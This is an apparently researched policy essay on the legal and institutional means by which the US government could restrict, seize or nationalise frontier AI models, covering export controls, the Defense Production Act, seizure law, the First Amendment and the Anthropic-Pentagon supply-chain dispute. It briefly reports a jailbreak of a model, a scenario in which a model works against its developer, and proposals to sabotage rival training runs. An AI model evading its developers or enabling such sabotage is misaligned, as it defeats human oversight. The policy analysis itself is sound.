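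Rozenshtein suggests another legal argument, that working attack code might itself qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would support blocking particular answers, and it might justify blocking all access if the filters could not reliably catch those answers. Officials would then have to prove that the filters were inadequate, which Anthropic disputed.

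On balance, the department had a plausible claim to authority over foreign staff who handled the weights and a weak one over ordinary customers. No court has settled the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

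Export cases often end because the dispute has become moot. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal as moot after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing the appellant's licences. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex., 2023), the government sought dismissal, arguing that the agency no longer regulated exports of the gun-printing files at issue. The 2018 act also exempts BIS from the ordinary statute for challenging agency decisions, so a plaintiff has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority. The government can therefore achieve everything it intended with a legally weak order before a judge considers it.

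### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept an order that promotes the national defence and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. An agency could use this power to get priority access to computing time or a commercial model. Another part of the act lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests.

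The act is much less useful for stopping a release. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the market. The chips that run a model may be scarce, but serving one more customer does not use up the model itself.

An agency might instead demand the weights, or a version with no safeguards. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and a developer would argue that it sells only access to a safeguarded model. The government would answer that it wants the same product with some restrictions removed. Judges usually defer to the president on defence procurement, but here they would have to decide whether the power to have an order filled first includes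 the power to have the product redesigned. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses the act to prohibit some cloud services to Russia, so in that respect it is better suited than export law to restricting remote access. A president could use it to cut off a named foreign army or company from a model. It would not cover Anthropic's sales to an American hospital, and it does not entitle an agency to take an American company's model for its own use.

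The act also forbids controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers arguably fall within that exception. Federal judges relied on the exception in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, another sign that judges will not read it too broadly to suit a president. A worldwide ban on a general-purpose model would face both the exception and this reluctance to read the act broadly.

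### Secrecy orders and restricted data

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. Breaking it is punishable by up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

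The act will cover few frontier models, because developers protect weights as trade secrets and do not describe them in patent applications. It could matter for a discovery that a model makes. If OpenAI had tried to patent a technique based on the encryption weaknesses disclosed in December 2026, the NSA could have asked for a secrecy order, though OpenAI could avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

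Ordinary classification has a similar gap. Under President Obama's 2009 order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out a company's independent research. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by treating information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" no matter who works it out, so a private physicist's calculations can be secret from the moment they exist.

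*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. The act covers AI only where a model contains or produces nuclear secrets, so anything wider would need a new statute. That statute would be difficult to write because the nuclear categories concern a few weapons and materials, while a category such as "advanced training methods" would cover work at many companies and universities, some of it already published. Classification would also leave fewer people able to tell whether an agency was exaggerating a danger or hiding its own misuse.

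### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. The majority held that command of the armed forces did not entitle the president to take private property to keep factories running at home.

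Later courts have relied on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Under its framework, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the president acts against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. Congress has never specifically authorised the seizure of an AI model, so a president who ordered one would have a much weaker legal case without an older statute to rely on.

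A 1948 US law, still in force, lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose commercial model probably does not qualify, although a version built under a military contract might. Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met the law's conditions when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

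If Congress did authorise a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation, normally the market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights probably qualify. The company might be owed little if the agency took a copy and the company could keep selling the model. If it had to stop selling, it could claim most of what the model would have earned before a better one replaced it.

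Compensation does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful. The steel companies got their mills back, but model weights would be harder to return because an agency could copy them long before a court ruled. A judge who ordered the copies deleted would depend largely on the agency's word that none remained. A company that wants the courts to protect its model therefore has to get an order before officials have access to the weights.

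### The free-speech objection

A developer can also invoke the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge granted an injunction, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

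Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The case shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the feared harm is great enough, but it left the law unsettled. Mark and Scher expect a scheme for classifying AI research to face the same demanding test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government might meet that test for a finished method of breaking widely used encryption, but probably not for research that raises only a general worry about where it could lead.

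In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program. A district court held that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place.

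Programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its billions of weights. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they note that the Ninth Circuit judges did not extend protection to object code. Weights still have some claim to protection, because researchers publish them partly so that others can study them. Text that a person produces with a model has a stronger claim, and an order that shuts off the model also stops people from producing that text.

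Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The Supreme Court set out the main ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: the censor must act by a short deadline and justify any ban, and a court must rule promptly. These protections would be worth having even if weights are not speech, because they also make it harder to delay a company for political reasons. Informal requests can raise the same problem. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone else's speech.

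### What Congress might authorise

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending in late June. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items that the export regulations already cover. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify a power an agency already has.

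The bill would fix the weakest part of the June order. It would not settle whether a model is a controlled item, and it would give the government no power over the release of a model to Americans.

A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would apply directly to domestic releases. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. If Congress does not pass the bill before its present term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

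Mark and Scher argue that courts will require a new statute for any general licensing scheme. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a statutory power to block dangerous models based on outside testing, with protection against favouritism. A well-drafted statute would make it easier for courts to uphold a justified shutdown and overturn an arbitrary one.

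### Telling a lawful restriction from an improvised one

An order is lawful only if it rests on a provision that covers the exact act it forbids, and if the facts behind it match the danger that the provision describes. Lutnick's order failed both tests, at least for ordinary customers. He relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to stop remote use by foreigners in every country.

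Officials should also treat comparable models alike. If Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, officials needed a reason for leaving them on sale. They may have had one, because Fable's underlying model was far more capable and a deeper jailbreak would have exposed more. Without a published reason, outsiders could not rule out that officials were acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

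Speed alone is poor evidence of abuse, since a real emergency may leave no time for a hearing, but officials can still give their reasons later. The Atlantic Council's proposal would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before a shutdown. The finding would go to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, because the controls on it lasted only 18 days. But the required finding might have helped, because officials would have had to explain at the start why a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor justified a worldwide ban. The department lifted the controls without publishing such an explanation, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register.

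## Choosing how much control to take: from early access to state ownership

The restrictions of June 2026 limited who could use Anthropic's models but left the company in possession of them. Some proposals go much further, up to a single national laboratory or state ownership of the companies. Six arrangements, from the least control to the most, divide the weights and the power to stop a use as follows:

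| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can stop a use | Gain in security and speed | Power it concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | The developer | The developer | Officials learn of dangers before release, at little cost in time | Advance knowledge of the model's abilities and the flaws it finds |
| Control of release | The developer | The developer; the government can also block customers | Defenders get time to repair software, but users wait | The choice of who gets the model first |
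| Government copies on classified networks | The developer and the agency | The agency, for its own copies | The agency can use secret data without an outside connection, but spies have another site to attack | Use that the developer cannot see |
| Supervised public-private project | The company, in facilities the government helps to guard | A joint board | Government-grade security with the company's own staff | Joint command by a few executives and officials |
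| One merged national project | The project | Its leaders and the president | Pooled chips, one organisation to guard, no domestic race | Command of the country's best models |
| Full state ownership | The state | The state | Little beyond a merger, with a risk of losing staff | Profits, appointments and commercial access as well |

The risk of rogue use rises most when an agency gets its own copies of a model. The developer can no longer cut off a suspicious user, and the agency may be the only body that reads the logs. Full state ownership would change who collects the profits and appoints the managers, but it would do little to help an analyst who wants to search intercepted messages for private reasons.

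### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means controlling a private company through contracts, rules and pressure, without owning it. The United States would probably try this before any takeover. Some frontier laboratories belong to companies worth trillions of dollars, which have built their products around the laboratories' models. Buying those companies would be extremely expensive, and seizing them would start a long legal fight.

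The government also has less drastic tools. It could station permanent inspectors in a laboratory, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, or require security clearances for key researchers. It could take a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, as the Trump administration did with US Steel in 2025.

The Cairo Review predicts that control will grow in stages. Officials first demand information about models and computing clusters, then attach conditions to training and release, then move some development into secure facilities with priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. Likely triggers include a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

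Officials can reverse any one of these steps, which is an advantage over a seizure. But the steps can also add up to something close to state control without Congress voting on the combined result. Each new contract or clearance rule looks minor compared with the arrangements already in place.

### The case for a national project

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a national "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. The commission advises Congress, and its 12 members voted unanimously for the report.

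The commission's specific requests were more ordinary than the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the items needed for the proposed project to receive a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for ordering goods. Neither request would merge the companies or take their model weights. The recommendation leaves open who would command the finished system.

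Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a more centralised project earlier that year in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. His main claim is a prediction that there would be some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, regardless of who was in office and whether anyone liked the idea. The researchers would not have to become federal employees. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and the government that the laboratories would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location.

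Aschenbrenner first argues that a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage, because good enough security would require help from the intelligence agencies, intense vetting and physical protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. It draws on a year of research into how to build a national project, and warns that securing one would not be easy either.

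His second argument is that elected governments should control military weapons, and that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would be one. He says the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He would involve Congress and have the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

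This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to a chief executive, but it relies on checks that AI may weaken. Aschenbrenner himself notes that an executive plotting a coup might not need the laboratory's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A government official with the same systems might also not need the cooperation of generals, whose refusal would otherwise be a check on misuse.

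Aschenbrenner also argues that a single project could slow down for safety when it had a lead, while competing companies would hesitate to stop first. He admits he is not confident that the government would be competent. By December 2026 the leading American laboratories had not merged, but officials had gained a large say over what the laboratories released.

### Whether rivals would allow it

A national project designed to withstand attack might provoke one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a desert compound full of researchers and chips that rivals could easily watch by satellite. They argue that China would not wait for the United States to build superintelligence, because it would fear both American domination and an American loss of control over the AI.

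"Superintelligence Strategy" expects states to sabotage any rival that gets too close to an AI monopoly. Spies or hackers would first corrupt a training run or the chips, then openly attack the cooling and power systems. As a last resort, a state might bomb the data centre. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Burying the data centre would be impractical, since construction could take three to five times as long and total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. Instead of a monopoly, the paper proposes deterrence, strict controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states, and competition between the great powers.

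The sabotage argument does not clearly favour private laboratories over a state project. If Beijing expects a private American company to build superintelligence and hand it to the Pentagon, it has much the same reason to sabotage that company as it would a state project. The main differences are that a state project's purpose is public and its targets are in one place. Hendrycks and his co-authors also assume that a state can tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. If it guesses wrong, its sabotage could start the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

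### Sharing command with executives or allies

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In October 2027 a leak reveals that its best model may be working against it, and the White House sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. In one of two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

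In AI 2027, the president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies agree in return for a place in the project, which avoids most of the legal obstacles to a forced merger. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve changes to the document that sets the AI's goals. Every member can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, to stop any one member from secretly using it against the others.

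Shared logs are a sensible defence against a single plotter, but they don't protect anyone outside the committee. Members who agree with one another could use the system against the legislature or the public, and no outsider would see the record. According to the scenario's own summary, this ending gives senior company and government figures "power over the fate of humanity".

Its authors do not recommend that ending. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their organisation proposed in July 2026 that superintelligence be delayed until 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

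Allied governments could also share control. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, bases its design on the body that ran the first global satellite communications system. When the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

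The United States accepted these limits to win over other countries during the Cold War. Private contractors built the technology, and Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40%.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill wants the project to hold a monopoly on AGI development and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Giving allies votes could help with the second aim, because an American president cannot dismiss a foreign government. But a vote matters only if the project follows it. Allies may never learn that the host country has copied the model's weights, whereas they can tell when someone launches a satellite without their consent. They would therefore need their own inspectors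 inside the data centres or a technical means of stopping the model from running. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than satellites. It published much of this work in January 2026 as *The International AGI Project Series* and does not currently plan to pursue it further.

### The dispute over ownership in 2026

By 2026 some politicians and journalists wanted public ownership for reasons that had little to do with espionage. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. In November the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing for taking the companies without paying their owners. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and therefore sees its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He names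 the Defense Production Act as the legal means of taking the companies.

The law is a serious obstacle, since the act no longer allows seizures and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. A seizure under a defence statute would bring the industry and the security state closer, unless Congress gave the models to a public owner independent of the security agencies.

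In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and softer "partnerships". He argues that when the government owns part of an industry, officials end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that innovation and free speech suffer. He would use broad taxes and generally applicable rules instead. Those could spread the wealth from AI and punish many harms, but they are less useful for determining whether a particular company's model weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

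A government can also own shares in a company without controlling it. According to Kalash (2026) in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Kalash supports small stakes but warns that a state with money in a company may be less willing to investigate it. He would put the shares in a separate public fund, cap or suspend their voting rights, and give the government no special power over what the models produce. On those terms, the stake would give the government neither custody nor command of the models, so it would add little to the risk of rogue use. But with a 50% voting stake, the government could block the board's choices and perhaps install its own directors.

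The companies are divided. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this was unlikely on the current path. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that took white-collar jobs and snubbed the military would bring about its own nationalisation. Futurism reported both remarks.

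### Running a laboratory whose staff refuse

A government that seizes a laboratory's chips and weights still cannot force its researchers to do good work. The Cairo Review gives this as a reason for even Beijing to hesitate, because a nationalised laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind despite privileged access to computing power. In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

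The same scenario contains the opposite argument. Earlier in 2027, the Pentagon requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety. Losing them hurts the company only somewhat, because AI already does most of the work.

Both sides can be right, because running a model takes far fewer people than creating its successor. If most of a laboratory's researchers walked out after a seizure, a small technical team could probably keep the existing model working, and officials could misuse it for months. But they would struggle to produce the next model, so the seized one would fall behind those of other companies. This gives staff bargaining power today, but that power will shrink as AI takes over more research.

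In the scenario, the company fires the safety sympathisers for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Vetting is necessary to keep out spies, but whoever controls it can also remove the employees most likely to report a crime by their superiors.

### China's control over private laboratories

The Cairo Review describes China's control over its AI laboratories as "state steering". The leading developers remain private or partly private and compete with one another, while the state directs them through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise the laboratories overnight, which the Review calls partly true but misleading.

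Much of this control comes through infrastructure. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in computing and support shared AI projects. The current five-year plan covers state purchase and leasing of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. A company that depends on state computing power has a strong reason to follow official guidance. But Beijing also wants the talent and speed of private firms, so a 2025 law reaffirms their place in the economy.

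Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, if a model caused a major political or security incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten licences and issue direct instructions before expropriating a laboratory. It finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are as deeply involved in military work as their American counterparts, although American officials have accused one, DeepSeek, of helping China's armed forces.

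China shows that private ownership and competition between companies are not enough to protect people from the state. Chinese developers hold their own model weights, and some publish them for anyone to download. But no independent court would support a developer that wanted to refuse an order from the party, and the leadership can effectively veto what any developer does on matters it cares about.

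### Whether one project would be safer

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the best direct comparison. It concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but that the answer is very uncertain. The disagreement over centralising depends on a few premises about racing, theft, checks on power and the danger from AI itself.

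A merger would end most racing between American companies, though regulation might also restrain it. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. In AI 2027, China has a tenth of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain has a fifth. A merger would raise OpenBrain's advantage from twice China's computing power to five times. A bigger lead could give the Americans time to pause and test their systems. But China might respond by centralising its own AI development, trying harder to steal the weights or turning to sabotage. In the scenario, its leaders also consider war. American officials who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically awkward to stop.

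Suppose four companies each face an independent 10% chance of losing their model weights to a spy in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A merged project would reduce the chance of theft as long as its risk stayed below 34%, even if it were three times as likely to be robbed as any one company.

That calculation overstates the benefit of merging in two ways. One flaw in shared software could expose several companies at once, so their risks overlap and the combined risk is lower than 34%. And a thief who steals from the weakest company may get only a mediocre model, while one who steals from the merged project gets the best in the country. The government could also help the four companies protect themselves, and if that halved each company's risk, the combined risk would fall to about 19% without a merger. The theft argument for a single project therefore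 depends on whether the government can secure one organisation but not several. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't secure several, but does not claim expertise in security.

The case against a merger is stronger when it comes to abuse. Rival companies have the skill to spot a competitor's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and they sell their models widely, so no single group has far better AI than everyone else. A well-designed national project could reproduce some of these safeguards. Forethought suggests limiting it to basic training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But competition forces companies to sell their models, while a national project would share its models only as long as its leaders followed the rules. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a powerful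 project from ignoring its own checks.

Separate companies provide this protection only if they can act independently. If they all depend on the same government contracts, and the same official can shut any of them down, they may all give in to the same unlawful demand. An American system like that would provide little more protection than China's.

How much weight to give each risk depends partly on how dangerous AI would be even if the people controlling it were honest. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is far more likely, and that only a single project would slow down in time, could reasonably accept a greater risk of political abuse.

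On present evidence, securing the companies separately looks better than merging them. It provides much of the same protection against theft, and the government could still merge them later. A national project would be very hard to break up once its leaders controlled the most powerful AI in the country. This judgement would change if officials showed they could not protect more than one organisation, or if someone designed checks that the project's own leaders could not remove.

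Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a government that waits for a crisis will merge the laboratories in a hurry, after spies have taken the weights. He thinks officials would need a couple of years to prepare. But most of that preparation does not require a merger. Officials could improve the companies' security now, and Congress could decide in advance who would command a national project and who could shut it down.

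## Setting the terms of use: who may refuse the government

Companies that sell AI models to the government usually attach conditions, as they do for other customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its conditions for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in response. The lawsuits that followed are the best public evidence of what a supplier can refuse and what consequences it may face for refusing.

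### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human involvement. The terms caused no dispute at first. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

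That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

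On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. An Anthropic executive then asked a military software vendor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

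Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

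Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Judge Lin's order dates that instruction to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations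 in different courts and filed both cases on 9 March.

Congress passed the law at issue in Lin's case after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the statute.

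The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a deployed model, and the government backed away from the claim. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language to say "I think we are very close here".

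The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions make no difference. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority excused the department's failure to follow required procedures as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals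 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

Katsas had a point about unpredictability, since nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths whatever the developer intended. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals it had since fixed. But the two limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before they approve it. Testing can miss a rare refusal, though it should catch a model that will not do its main job.

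The Pentagon could apply the majority's reading to any leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

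Anthropic filed that petition with the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

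For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The federal court ruling that allows this does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Mythos at the NSA, and what OpenAI accepted

The NSA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then telling a court that Anthropic was too dangerous to be its supplier. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", as Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts. An exception for an unusually useful tool is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a model that searches for weaknesses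 in networks is one of the worst products to accept from a saboteur.

The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic does not allow. He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, but a RedState report sympathetic to the Pentagon lists it among the uses the company permitted.

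Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out domestic mass surveillance, and it bars the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would run the model only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and with its security-cleared staff involved. It also said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so officials could not loosen the limits later by rewriting a policy.

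Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The companies may differ less than their quarrel suggests. Both named surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions, while OpenAI tied at least its weapons limit to rules the government had written. That made the limit easier for the Pentagon to accept, but it also means the limit forbids little that the government's own rules did not already forbid.

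### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026 Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for all the national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A few of its clauses determine who controls a model after an agency has bought it.

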